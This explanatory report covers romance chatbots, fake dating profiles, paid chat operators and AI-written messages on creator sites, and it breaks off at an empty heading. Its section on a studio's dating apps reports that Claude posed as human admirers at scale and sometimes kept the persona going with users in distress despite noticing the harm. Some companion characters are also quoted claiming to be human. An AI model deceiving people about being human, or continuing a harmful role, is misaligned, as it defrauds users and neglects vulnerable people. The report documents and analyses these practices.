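# Romance and companionship chatbots: simulated flirtation, paying users and deception

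## What romance chatbots are and how they earn money

A romance chatbot is software that has flirtatious or romantic conversations with a person, usually by text and usually for a company that earns money from them. Some companies sell the software openly as an AI girlfriend, boyfriend or spouse, while others let customers believe that a human admirer is writing. The software plays a persona, an invented character with a name, photographs, a history and a distinct manner, and some companies hire people to help play it.

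### Three arrangements

A companion app openly sells ongoing conversation with an AI character as friend or partner, so customers know they are buying an AI companion. On Replika, a well-known example, a new user answers a long questionnaire about their wishes and mental health, then designs a single companion. It appears as an animated figure in a room that the user can furnish. The app also keeps a "diary", written in the companion's voice, about what it supposedly did while the user was away. Replika's app store description offers a "romantic partner or mentor". For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined Replika and four other popular companion apps (Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky) by opening accounts, buying subscriptions and recording what appeared on the screen. Their sessions were short, so they describe only a new user's first days.

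An undisclosed bot is chat software that a service passes off as a person. Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, ran such bots behind invented women's profiles years before software could hold a real conversation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a China-based studio that built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human and used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas talking with at least 25,000 people.

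The same studio used both software and hired people to deceive users. About a quarter of the profiles in the feed belonged to real people the studio had recruited as gig workers. They handled what Claude could not do, such as live video calls and following a user back on social media. After seeing a real person on video, a user had less reason to doubt the other profiles. The workers wrote little themselves, because a smaller AI model proposed three replies and the worker tapped one. The studio paid them for each message, call and follow-back. Other services employ chat operators, who are paid to write or send messages in the name of a persona and whom the customer never sees.

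Hired people and software also work together in outright romance scams, which try to get targets to send money to a partner who does not exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its members manually prompted ChatGPT for part of the work and used an automated chatbot for the rest.

### The software behind the persona

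The chatbots in these cases run on language models, except for Ashley Madison's early bots, which followed scripts. A language model is software that developers train on large amounts of text to produce the next words of a conversation. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the message is complete.

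The character comes from a persona prompt, a block of instructions that the company places before the conversation and the user normally does not see. It might describe Elena, a 34-year-old nurse in Leeds who teases, writes short messages and cannot stand her manager. If the user asks how work was, the model will probably reply with a short, teasing complaint about the manager. A prompt can also include business instructions. The dating-app studio used its prompt to instruct Claude never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for photographs or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages.

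An ordinary language model retains nothing from one reply to the next, so the service sends it the persona prompt and the recent messages each time. A model can take in only so much text at once, and several months of conversation will exceed that limit. Services therefore store notes outside the model, such as that the user's sister is having an operation on Friday, and insert the relevant ones into the prompt. On Saturday the chatbot, Elena, asks how the operation went. To the user, it looks as if someone has been thinking of them, but the service has retrieved a note from a database. Some apps exaggerate this feature, and Rauh and colleagues list claims of "infinite" memory among the misleading statements they recorded.

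Scripted bots sent prepared lines on a timer or matched a user's message against keywords. A line such as "what are you up to tonight?" can work as an opening to thousands of strangers, but the script tends to fail a few messages later because nobody has written an answer to the particular question a man asks. A site that wanted him to keep paying had to pass him to a human writer. A language model can answer his question in his own language, and one company can run thousands of such conversations at once. The studio's Claude personas accounted for roughly 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or up to 94 for each person they reached.

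According to Anthropic, the studio's prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-play or companion service, and no single exchange revealed the charges or the deception. A companion app and a fraudulent dating app can therefore send a user the same sentence. They differ in what the company told the user beforehand and what it does with the user's trust.

### Why a longer conversation is worth more

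Sellers earn money in four main ways: subscriptions, charges per message, extra payments for photographs or gifts, and advertising. Most combine several. Each of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested sold subscriptions and had its own currency. HiWaifu also showed a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat. According to the Chinese business bulletin *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (中华网, 2026), Dootchi, a companion app that a Chinese team built for foreign markets, offers its basic functions free, shows advertisements and sells tiered subscriptions.

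In-app currencies are prepaid units, called credits or coins, that a user spends to send messages, see photographs or match with someone. On the studio's dating apps, matching and messaging used up a quota, which the user refilled with coins. Credits make it harder for users to see how much real money they have spent, and a small leftover balance gives them a reason to come back. Companion apps sell many things for credits. Replika's users can buy items for the companion, and Linky's users can pay to draw cards of varying rarity in a game of chance. In Paradot, white skin tones for the character cost more than any others.

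This example uses invented prices to show how the length of a conversation affects each kind of income. Suppose one user sends 20 messages a day, or 600 in a 30-day month, and another sends 60 a day, or 1,800.

| Way of charging | Invented terms | 20 messages a day | 60 messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits | 10 cents per message | $60 a month | $180 a month |
| Photos and gifts | One $5 offer every 50 messages; the user accepts one in ten | $6 a month | $18 a month |
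| Advertising | One advertisement every five messages, worth 1 cent | $1.20 a month | $3.60 a month |
| Subscription | $15 a month until the user cancels | $75 in all | $150 in all |

Revenue from credits, gifts and advertising triples when users send three times as many messages. A subscriber pays the same $15 however much they write, so heavier use can raise subscription revenue only through retention, the share of users who are still active after a set time. The last row assumes that one in five of the lighter users cancels each month and one in ten of the heavier users. Lighter users then stay for five months on average and pay $75, while heavier users stay for ten and pay $150. Long conversations may not be what makes people stay, since heavy users may have liked the app more from the start. Still, a company that believes long conversations improve retention has a reason to raise engagement,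 meaning measured use such as messages sent, minutes spent or days returned. Some companies build a reward model, which scores candidate replies by how likely they are to keep the user talking.

Every reply also costs the seller money, because language models need expensive computers to run. At a tenth of a cent per reply, the figures in the table hardly change. At half a cent, the lighter user costs $3 a month and the heavier one $9. After this cost, the subscription service earns $60 from each over the whole membership ($12 a month for five months from the lighter user, $6 a month for ten months from the heavier one). The advertising-funded service loses money on both, and three times as much on the heavier user. Only the services that charge by the message or photograph would still clearly gain from longer conversations.

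Character.AI, a platform where people chat with characters created by other users, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. This American procedure lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company as telling the court that high costs, possible litigation liabilities and its dealings with regulators had contributed to an "inability to generate sufficient cash flows". Koebler (2026) concludes from the filings, in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, that the business would have been unsustainable even without the lawsuits, and that attempts to reduce the product's running costs had failed. The company told its users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the service would stay up during the search for a buyer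 and would close if no workable bid came. A large and devoted audience evidently does not guarantee a profit, and a company in that position has a strong incentive to find more ways to charge for the time people spend.

### How many people use them, and how many call it romance

The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025, according to a press count that Rauh and colleagues cite. Talkie, an app built around AI characters, had more than 30 million monthly users in July 2026, according to data from the tracking site aicpb.com that 中华网 published. Chai and Replika each had millions of active users in September 2025, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*. These user figures include everyone who opens the app, and most of the apps offer friendship, fantasy and games alongside romance, so the figures are an upper limit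 on the romantic audience and are little help in estimating how many people pay.

The same Chinese bulletin cites the analytics firm AppMagic's ranking of AI apps by income from in-app purchases in July 2026. Several of the top ten were built on virtual characters. ChatGPT ranked first with more than $200 million that month, far ahead of the rest.

The most direct figure on romance comes from a study before September 2025, in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Replika advertises romantic partners, so its users are hardly typical of people who talk to chatbots. A survey of the wider population, presented in September 2026 in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have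 significant social or emotional interactions with language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider the AI a friend. Friendship is a much looser description than romance, so the romantic share must be smaller, unless many people with an AI lover would not also call it a friend.

The software company Norton reported in January 2026 that 67% of online daters worldwide were open to dating an AI chatbot. Tait (2026) repeats this figure in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*. The figure doesn't show how many people actually date chatbots, and it covers only people who date online. Tait also describes Vera, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who began using AI for small tasks such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she and a customised version of Claude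 had exchanged declarations of love. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait. Counts of companion apps miss people like her, who use a general-purpose chatbot.

Surveys cannot measure how many people use undisclosed bots, because those users believe they have been talking to a person and would say so. The only figures come from the rare occasions when someone sees an operator's records, as with Anthropic's figure of 25,000.

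### Two questions

Two questions recur in the rest of this report: does the user know that the other party is a machine, and whose interest does the conversation serve?

Companies market companion apps as AI, but an app that discloses this in the app store may not disclose it in the chat. In November 2026 the law scholar Andelka Phillips asked characters on several companion services whether they were human, and Phillips's *The Ticker Tape* prints their replies. Some of the characters that denied being machines were obviously fictional, such as one playing Oscar Wilde. But a character on Nastia that was not playing such an obvious fictional role replied "yes, I'm human" and added that it was "fully flesh and blood". Another Nastia character gave a mostly straightforward answer. These are single exchanges and show only that such replies occur. On Linky, users can message one another as well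 as the AI characters, and Rauh and colleagues could not always tell whether a person or an AI character had written to them.

Even when users know they are talking to a chatbot, their interests can conflict with the seller's. A user who wants company and a seller who earns from conversation often want the same thing, but not when the user would do better to close the app, keep the money or call a friend. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a national poll from May 2026 in which 22% of American adults who use language models said they had felt manipulated, though the poll covered every kind of use, not just romance. Researchers use the term dark pattern for a design that steers users into choices that serve the company at their expense. Rauh and colleagues describe an example in Paradot, which told the user that the companion was forming memories of their time together,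 then showed an offer to upgrade when the user tapped to see them.

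## Scripted bots and hired writers on paid dating sites

Dating sites that use fake profiles of women usually let men sign up for free. A new user soon gets a message from a woman who seems to live nearby, and the site asks him to pay when he tries to reply. If the site sells subscriptions, it has his money at that point, but a site that sells credits has to keep the exchange going to keep earning.

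### JDI Dating and the subscription

JDI Dating, a company based in England, ran 18 dating sites, including cupidswand.com and flirtcrowd.com. In October 2014 it settled with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the agency's first action against an online dating service. According to the FTC (2014), new members began receiving messages as soon as they set up a free profile. The messages appeared to come from people nearby who were attracted to them or wanted to meet, but almost all came from computer-generated profiles called "Virtual Cupids". Members could reply only if they bought a membership, which cost $10 to $30 a month.

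The membership then renewed automatically unless the member cancelled at least 48 hours before it ran out. JDI explained this only in dense terms behind a link that members did not have to open. The profiles therefore had to convince a member only until he entered his card number, because renewals then brought in money whether or not anyone wrote to him again.

JDI agreed to pay $616,165 in redress. The settlement required the company to tell potential members clearly that they would receive messages from people who do not exist, but it did not ban virtual profiles.

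### Ashley Madison's engagers

Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, sold credits to its users. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) lists 15.8 million male and 3.2 million female profiles from the United States since 2002, a ratio of about five to one. The site still told new male members in its welcome message that it had "thousands of women" in their city looking for a discreet affair.

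The company made up for the shortage with what it called engager profiles. Annalee Newitz, then editor-in-chief of the technology site Gizmodo, described the work in *The Fembots of Ashley Madison*, drawing on internal emails that hackers published in August 2015. Staff and contractors wrote the profiles, known in the office as "angels", country by country before each launch. A 2013 status report listed 500 finished angels for India, with 298 photographs. When one employee asked whether the same picture could appear in two states, a colleague said no, because members travelled and might notice. The FTC alleged that the company took photographs and other details from members who had not used their accounts for at least a year. According to *$17.5 Million Settlement with Owner of AshleyMadison.com* (2016), the company sometimes cropped or hid the faces and left the bodies.

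Newitz then examined the site's leaked source code in Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots*. A program took over a dormant profile and opened with a line from a fixed list, such as "u busy?" or "anybody home? lol". The developers randomised the start times so that the bots would not all appear at once, and they wanted one chatting in every state or province that had non-paying men. If a man answered, the bot could send a few longer lines, including a confession about sleeping with friends' boyfriends. According to the FTC, the company sent these messages to members who had no credits, and a man who clicked to reply landed on a payment page.

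The code also contained a separate bot for men who had paid $250 for a "guaranteed affair". It seems to have urged them to buy credits and then passed them to an outside "affiliate", which Newitz thought probably supplied a real person to chat with.

Newitz found 70,572 accounts marked as bots in the database, 70,529 of them female. Bots had sent mail to about 20 million of the 31 million men in the database and opened chats with about 11 million. The FTC counted fewer, with 28,417 engager profiles in 2014, all but three of them female. Its count covers only that year, whereas the leaked database may include profiles the company had already retired.

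Newitz arrived at these counts after misreading three columns in the database. The columns seemed to record when members last used their mail or chat, so Newitz first reported that only about 12,000 of the site's 5.5 million female profiles belonged to active women. They actually recorded when a bot had last contacted each member, so they cannot show how many real women used the site. The company had rejected the 12,000 figure, telling Fortune (2015) that nearly 88,000 women had joined in the previous week and that it had 1.2 paying men for every active woman. That ratio leaves out the men who had not paid, who were the ones the bots wrote to.

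The columns hold one date for each member, so the 20 million and 11 million are numbers of men, although Light (2016), in *The Rise of Speculative Devices*, reports them as numbers of messages. Light also registered on the site as a single man looking for women and hid the profile from other members. In just over three months, the account received 75 system messages urging contact with particular women. None of those women could have seen the profile, though some may have been real.

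Internal documents show that men trying to communicate with a bot made 80% of first purchases on Ashley Madison, according to Morris (2016), in *Ashley Madison Used Chatbots to Lure Cheaters, Then Threatened to Expose Them*. Uproxx's *Ashley Madison’s Army Of Fembots Pulled In 80 Percent Of New Business* divides the figure into 59% who bought credits after a bot had contacted them and 21% who bought them to message a fake account. These figures cover only first purchases, and by the company's own account in Fortune, about 70% of revenue came from repeat purchases.

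Some of these men would probably have bought credits anyway. Gizmodo's *One Chart That Shows How Much Money Ashley Madison Made Using Bots* draws on an April 2012 email thread between two executives, which gives better evidence of the bots' effect. Monthly profits in Canada rose from $60,000 to $110,000 when the company switched the engagers on, according to Uproxx. If four in five sales had depended on bots, sales should have risen fivefold. The 83% rise in profits is large but much smaller than that, and something else may have changed in the same months.

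Ashley Madison's owner shut down its fake profiles in the United States, Canada and Australia in 2014 and elsewhere by late 2015, according to Reuters' *Ashley Madison Site Owner Paid $1.66 Million to Settle FTC Case* (2016). Some American users kept exchanging messages with foreign bots until late 2015. In December 2016 the company settled with the FTC, 13 states and the District of Columbia. The case also covered the company's poor data security and a $19 deletion service that left customers' data on its systems.

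The settlement was nominally $17.5 million. It included an $8.75 million judgment for the FTC (2016), which agreed to suspend the rest once the company had paid $828,500. The states received another $828,500. New York's attorney general said the company could not afford more. The renamed parent company, ruby (2016), put the total paid at $1,657,000 and said it neither admitted nor denied the allegations. More than 1.4 million Americans had paid for the site's services between 2002 and 2015, so the payment was less than $1.20 per customer. It was also less than two weeks' average US revenue for the site in 2015, when that revenue totaled $47.4 million.

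### Chat operators

Ashley Madison's president said in 2016 that "bots are widespread in the industry", according to Morris. But scripted bots soon run out of answers, so companies have hired people to write to men and keep them buying credits.

The fullest description is the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Please Acknowledge the Dick’* (2023), a joint investigation with VICE World News. A reporter worked undercover for Texting Factory, a company that supplies chat operators to sex-chat sites. The team also interviewed operators in countries including the Philippines, Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Latvia and the UK, who between them had worked for nine such companies. Advertisements for these jobs are vague. One, quoted in brennan.day's *Are NSFW AI Companions Actually Just Exploited Workers in Developing Countries*, offers "interactive and creative communication". The same piece describes a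 trained air cargo agent in Nairobi who took the work because labelling data for AI systems barely paid enough to live on.

An operator who logs in to Texting Factory joins a conversation already under way. The screen shows the persona's photographs and invented details next to a constantly updated file on the customer, including his job, marital status and hobbies. The file lets one operator take over from another without asking the customer something the persona should already know, much as stored notes do for a chatbot. The operator has five minutes to reply, and then a different conversation appears. The reporter wrote to an 83-year-old man as a 26-year-old woman, and moments later to a 62-year-old man as a 58-year-old woman.

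Texting Factory requires at least 75 characters per message and prefers more than 150. Each message should pick up something from the conversation or the file and end with a question, because the customer needs another credit to answer it. The company scores operators on how well they get men to respond, and it can cut their pay for mistakes or for copying and pasting. Operators must never agree to a phone call or a meeting, but they must not refuse outright, so they make excuses as the woman they are playing, such as a dentist's appointment or a phone that is being repaired. The training materials tell them to "keep the customer's interest, curiosity and hope alive".

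Other workers, called profile creators, write short biographies to fit the photographs. "Pokers" send sexually explicit opening messages that often propose a meeting, which the operators then have to postpone. A man who loses interest gets a "trigger" message. One customer had been writing to the same woman's profile for three years, and several people had answered as her.

The companies also push operators to work long hours. One operator in Zimbabwe had a weekly minimum and lost the job after refusing extra shifts. Another in the Philippines earned the equivalent of $90 to $130 a week for eight to ten hours a day. Some customers talk of killing themselves. Texting Factory trains operators not to discuss suicide, while Cloudworkers, a similar company in Switzerland, has its operators move the conversation to a "panic room" where team leaders take over. None of the companies answered the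 Bureau's requests for comment.

### What one message earns

The customer pays more than $1 to send a message, and the hired writer earns about 6 cents for each one they write. If every message from a writer brings one paid reply, at least 94 cents of each dollar is left after the writer's pay. But the site also pays for unanswered messages. If half of the messages bring a reply, wages come to 12 cents per paid reply and leave 88 cents, and if only one in ten does, they come to 60 cents and leave 40. At about one in 17 nothing is left, which helps to explain the rule about ending with a question.

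The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reporter sent 130 messages and could invoice for €7.85. If each message had brought one reply, customers would have spent at least $130. Ashley Madison had considered giving real women a similar share. According to Gizmodo, one of its engineers mocked up a system in 2015 that would credit a woman with 5% of the profit from a man's purchase if she engaged him within 20 to 30 minutes of it. Newitz found no sign that the company ever used the system.

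The site has to spend some of the remainder on finding customers. Qurium (2025), a group that investigates online infrastructure, traced how those customers arrive. Affiliate marketers advertise on social media or send spam, using personal links that earn them a commission. The links lead to a routing service, which sends each person to a dating site suited to their country and language. One such service, Los Pollos, sent people to sites run by the Nexxie Group in Cyprus. Nexxie's recruitment arm, vDesk, hires freelance "customer service representatives" who play invented profiles through software called Ziimaxx.

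Qurium worked mainly from web addresses, servers and company registers. These can show which firms are connected, but not how they divide the money. They also suggest that the business survives scandals. Cupid plc, a British dating company, sold its sites after journalists and former staff reported in 2013 that employees were running fake profiles. Qurium found 470 active web addresses on infrastructure that Cupid once ran, and reports that fake profiles and automated messages continue there. Qurium had written in 2024 to two businessmen connected with Nexxie about links between dating advertisements and Russian disinformation, but received no reply.

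### Profiles "for entertainment"

Many of these companies tell customers that some profiles are invented, but rarely where a customer would look. On JDI's sites, the only sign was a small "v" inside a "C" on the profile page. The FTC thought users were unlikely to see the symbol, let alone understand it. A chat operator described a similar system to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in which a butterfly or other icon marks a woman as not real, but only the terms and conditions explain the icon.

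Users who joined Ashley Madison accepted terms stating that some profiles did not belong to real people and that the site created profiles for its own purposes, according to BGR's *Ashley Madison warned users they'd be flirting with fembots* (2015). The company changed the wording many times. One version, which Uproxx prints, warned that profiles and messages "may not be true, accurate or authentic and may be exaggerated or fantasy". A reader could easily take that as a warning about members who lie about their age. The Nexxie Group's terms are now more direct. Qurium found a recent addition stating that the company operates fake profiles to improve the user's experience, and observed that the sites' advertising gives the opposite impression.

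Sites connected with Texting Factory describe their service as "designed for pleasure and entertainment", and customers must click through a disclaimer. The company's training materials say it is "assumed" that customers know the characters are fictitious, but forbid operators from ever revealing that they are paid to chat. If a customer asks "specifically and directly" whether the woman is real, the operator may reply that she is only there to chat and that physical contact is impossible, which does not tell him that she is invented. When the Bureau posed as a customer and asked, it instead received a promise that the character was who she said she was.

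A customer therefore sees the woman's photograph, her message and the price before he pays, but the explanation is in a text he can accept without reading. The Bureau concluded that most of the men believed they were writing to real women. It based this on conversations its reporter saw and on operators' descriptions, not on a survey, but the men's behaviour supports it. The 83-year-old kept asking the woman to call him, which he is unlikely to have done if he understood that she was a character.

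### The Social Discovery Group

The Social Discovery Group, based in Malta, denies that its sites have any such profiles. It runs Dating.com, AmoLatina, DateMyAge and many other dating sites where customers pay for each interaction, and it says every profile must belong to the real person who uses it. In July 2026 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published an investigation based on payment records, job advertisements, court documents and interviews with customers, most of whom were women.

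One of them, Maria, a 51-year-old in Cyprus, wrote for nearly two years to "Dan, 45" on AmoLatina. A credit cost her between 40 and 80 cents, depending on how many she bought at once. A minute of basic chat took one credit, an email ten, and opening or sending a video fifteen. An email cost $4 to $8, far more than a message on the sites that Texting Factory serves. Maria spent $61,141 on Dan and two other men, none of whom would talk to her in a live video call. She then traced Dan's pictures to a Brazilian model. When she complained, AmoLatina sent her a recorded video of him as proof that he was genuine. It later offered her a €1,500 refund, which she declined.

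Dan used AmoLatina for free, but the site sets weekly quotas for people who don't pay. They have to log in three or more times and be online for a total of eight hours or longer. They must also answer 60% of emails within 72 hours and 60% of chats within ten minutes. Someone looking for a partner has little reason to accept these quotas, but they would suit someone who earned money from the conversations. The company says it allows free accounts because many people in poorer countries cannot afford credits.

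It also says that it does not pay free users or employ models or chat operators, directly or indirectly. It acknowledges hiring outside marketing partners to recruit free users, translate for them and help update their profiles, but says it forbids these partners to pay users or write on their behalf. It told ICIJ that several of the models had passed its identity checks, but that the checks do not cover a user's occupation, location or intentions.

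A Colombian model, however, told ICIJ that a photographer had paid her about $83 for her first set of profile pictures and that other people did all the writing. A man using the name Robert Wilson wrote to one customer that he earned $400 a month overseeing a team of chat operators on the group's sites. At AmoLatina's prices, 50 to 100 emails would cover his monthly pay. The company said that Wilson was an outside contractor who had broken its rules, and that he had threatened to spread disinformation unless it paid him more. ICIJ confirmed that several people in one of Wilson's videos had worked for the group, but they did not respond to its questions.

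The Russian news outlet Verstka, whose findings ICIJ reports, described an operation in Georgia called Web Flex where people worked in shifts, posing as users of Dating.com and AnastasiaDate. Web Flex's database held about 2,000 models' profiles. The Social Discovery Group says that the leaders of Web Flex were never its employees, and that it has hired an outside firm to investigate and suspended payments to its affiliate partner.

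These accounts do not show who wrote to a particular customer. Maria still believes she was talking to the model himself at least some of the time, and another model says someone stole his pictures. A former customer's lawsuit alleging that the sites are full of fake profiles using paid models' photographs went to arbitration and is still pending. But the model, Wilson and the Web Flex workers, who had different roles in different countries, all described one person appearing in the profile while others wrote the messages.

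Some of the chatting is now automated. ICIJ found three Ukrainian software companies selling tools that let a chat operator run many accounts at once on the Social Discovery Group's sites. One of them, ChatOS, offers ready-made phrases and an autopilot that keeps chatting when the operator is offline. The group says it had no part in making or selling such tools and prohibits profiles run by bots.

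## Language models passed off as human admirers

A language model can do a chat operator's work for thousands of customers at once and at far lower cost, which gives dishonest dating services a reason to switch. The best-documented example is the China-based studio's network of dating apps, which Anthropic exposed in September 2026 as case GTG-15001.

### Inside the dating apps

The studio used Claude to build the apps and to run most of the profiles on them. The apps, which included ROMI, LUMA and GRACECHAT, targeted users in the United States.

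A new user swiped through a mix of Claude's personas and the studio's gig workers, with no way to tell the two apart. Anthropic's description implies that the feed held only these two groups. If so, the user never saw another customer looking for a date.

Before anyone wrote a message, the studio's servers generated fake likes and visits to the user's profile so a newcomer would think several people were already interested. An image-editing model made pictures for the personas. A small model from another company rated faces for attractiveness and screened photos and voice recordings.

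After a user matched with a persona, Claude wrote to them on its own, following the fixed stages in the studio's prompt. Anthropic has not published that prompt. When no worker was free, the servers could play a pre-recorded "video".

The studio also tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. It could have used this information to show those users more of the gig workers, for instance, but Anthropic does not report what the studio did with it. The studio also hid parts of the apps from Apple's and Google's reviewers, including the route to outside payment companies.

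### Why the studio still paid people

The studio needed gig workers for the video calls and social media follows Claude could not handle, but it automated most of their writing. When a worker tapped a suggested reply, this cancelled any reply Claude was about to send, so Claude was apparently set up to write in the workers' names as well. A user who had just seen a real face on a call might go back to chatting with software under the same name.

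*Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, treats this division of labour as the important change. The studio used software for the long hours of chat and brought in a person when users were most likely to have doubts, rather than trying to make the software pass every test. A small staff can make thousands of invented people look plausible this way, whereas one person can keep up only a few sincere relationships.

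The workers probably made the app as a whole more believable, rather than the particular persona a user had fallen for. Anthropic describes separate profiles for workers and personas, and a worker's face on a video call would not match a persona's invented one. Huxiu's account, however, suggests that a worker could step in for any persona.

Workers made up only a quarter of the feed, but if matches came from it at random, a user with five matches had a 76% chance of matching with at least one worker (1 − 0.75⁵). That person could take a video call, and the user then had some reason to trust the other four matches.

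### How much the personas wrote

Dividing the 2.36 million messages among the 4,700 personas and the 25,000 users gives these averages:

| | Messages in two weeks | Messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 2.36 million | 169,000 |
| Average persona | about 500 | 36 |
| Average user | about 94 | 7 |

The averages per persona and per user are upper limits, because Anthropic's counts of personas and users are minimums. They are also a poor guide to the length of a typical conversation, since some users probably left after a few messages while others stayed for hundreds, and one user could talk to several personas. If the average user talked to three, conversations would have averaged about 31 messages.

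A person could write 36 messages a day, so a single persona's output would not have looked superhuman. The savings came from running thousands of personas. A chat operator who took the full five minutes Texting Factory allows for each reply would write 96 messages in an eight-hour shift, and the studio would have needed about 1,750 such shifts every day. At 6 cents a message, two weeks of writing would have cost about $142,000 in wages. Anthropic has not published what the studio paid for Claude or what it earned from users.

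No one outside the studio knows who the users were. iFeng's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026) points out that Anthropic does not give their ages, sexes or losses. The article likens the apps to a scheme known in Chinese slang as 崩老头, in which invented women chat with men to get them to pay. The comparison may well be right, but it relies on a guess about who the victims were.

Official fraud figures are unlikely to show how many people pay to chat with software they believe is human. Americans' losses to romance scams rose 38% in 2025 to nearly $1 billion, and people over 60 lost more than half of that, according to FBI data in KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. But someone who spends $40 on coins, gets no date and never learns that the other party was software has no reason to report a crime.

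### Why Claude stayed in character

Claude answered as the persona in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The studio's prompt looked ordinary, and its service resembled a companion app, where a character who claims to be human may be part of a story the user chose. Users of the studio's apps had not chosen a story, but Claude did not receive the advertising that misled them or the screen where they bought coins.

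This explains most of the failure. In a few of the sampled exchanges, however, the model did identify the harm in its reasoning, the working text it produces before a reply. Some of these users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but Claude still replied as the persona. Even the chat-operator firm Cloudworkers hands suicidal customers over to team leaders. A model does not need to know about the coins to stop playing the persona for someone in distress, so better training could fix this part even if the fraud stayed hidden.

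Detecting the fraud requires evidence from outside the conversation. The studio reached Claude through resellers that rotated accounts to get around Anthropic's ban on use from China. Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through signs of account abuse. It banned the studio's accounts, passed details of the apps to Apple and Google, and alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio used. Because the studio already used those companies' models, it may be able to replace Claude.

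In 2025 Anthropic had already found someone offering other scammers a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages for them. The studio went further by running the apps, the profiles and the conversations itself.

### Invented faces and flirtatious promoters

Other schemes use AI to attract customers to a paid site, and it is harder to find out who writes to those customers afterwards. Graphika's *Fauxmantic Overtures* describes more than 70 social media accounts, groups and pages that promoted dating sites with AI-made pictures and short videos of invented singles, such as wealthy men and older women. The links led to 26 niche dating sites. Anyone who tried to register there landed on one of ten other sites, which charged users.

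Graphika, which investigates deceptive activity online, found little generative AI in romance scams for a 2025 report but has seen more since. It studied this network's advertising, not the conversations, so its research does not show whether paying customers were talking to software, a hired writer or another person looking for company.

Malwarebytes' *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* describes chats with several accounts that seemed designed to lead people to paid pages. The accounts opened with similar flirtatious lines and asked much the same questions about the man's location, interests and job. They stayed in character through obvious attempts to expose them as bots. Malwarebytes acknowledges that prepared replies could produce the same behaviour, so the chats do not prove that a language model wrote the messages.

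### Machine-written messages from real creators

OnlyFans is a subscription site, best known for pornography, where performers and other "creators" sell pictures, videos and private messages. Many creators use management agencies, which employ chat operators known as "chatters" to write messages in the creator's name. Subscribers are deceived about who is writing to them, but the person in the pictures is real and has usually agreed to the arrangement, unlike on fake dating profiles, where the faces are stolen or invented.

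Software sellers began offering agencies a cheaper replacement in 2023. One seller, ChatPersona, had more than 110 agency clients after eight months, according to Fortune's *AI is coming for the OnlyFans chat industry* (2024). The agencies bought 10,000 chats at a time, and some bought more every few days. These figures come from the company's founder, Kunal Anand, who had wanted software that "could mimic the creator perfectly". Developers used real creators' chats to train these systems in both sexual talk and sales technique.

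Some agencies confirmed to the press that they used such software. Reuters' *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don't have to* (2024) found that sellers advertised it openly to agencies, but subscribers were not told about it. NEO Agency managed about 70 creators and used a chatbot called FlirtFlow for half of them, according to Digital Watch's *AI chatbots impersonate OnlyFans creators*. The bot made small talk to collect personal information that could help the agency sell more to the subscriber. It suited accounts with large numbers of subscribers, but agencies still preferred human chatters for more personal conversations and unusual sexual tastes.

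Botly, an Australian company, used software to write replies that a human then sent, in what the company said were more than 100,000 chats a month. The gig workers on the studio's dating apps worked in almost the same way. Someone read each message before it went out, but subscribers were paying for the attention of a creator who neither wrote the replies nor spent time on the chats.

These numbers date from 2024. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so agencies probably use them more now.

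### What the platforms allow

The main creator sites have different rules. OnlyFans' terms prohibit chatbots like FlirtFlow, according to Digital Watch. The site also requires creators to label AI-generated content, according to a clause recorded in May 2026 by ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' terms. However, a subscriber can't tell from a label on a picture who is answering his messages.

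In *Can I post AI-generated content?*, the creator site Hidden allows AI-made pictures of the verified creator if it is clear that they are AI-generated, but bans chatbots from private messages, which must come from the creator. This is the clearest of the rules, and it probably matches what a subscriber would assume.

Fanvue welcomes AI creators and lets creators automate their private messages and voice notes, according to Sacra's *AI Commoditizes OnlyFans Creator Attention*. It also accepts face-swapped pictures if the creator verifies the real model behind them. Fanvue's *How do I know if a creator is AI* explains that every AI creator has a tag at the bottom of the profile text. Fans must check for it before subscribing, and those who miss it cannot get a refund on the grounds that the creator is AI.

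A tag on the profile is much easier to find than a clause in the terms and conditions, but customers still have to scroll to the end of a flirtatious self-description to learn that no person wrote it. The tag also applies to the whole account rather than to each message, so subscribers to a real performer can't tell from it whether she or her software has just replied.

Bans on passing off chatbots as people are hard to enforce. Subscribers who sued OnlyFans argued that the company could recognise accounts run by teams of chatters, because several people logged in at once from distant places. Software can answer every subscriber from a single connection, so fully automated accounts might not show that pattern.

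### The chatter lawsuits

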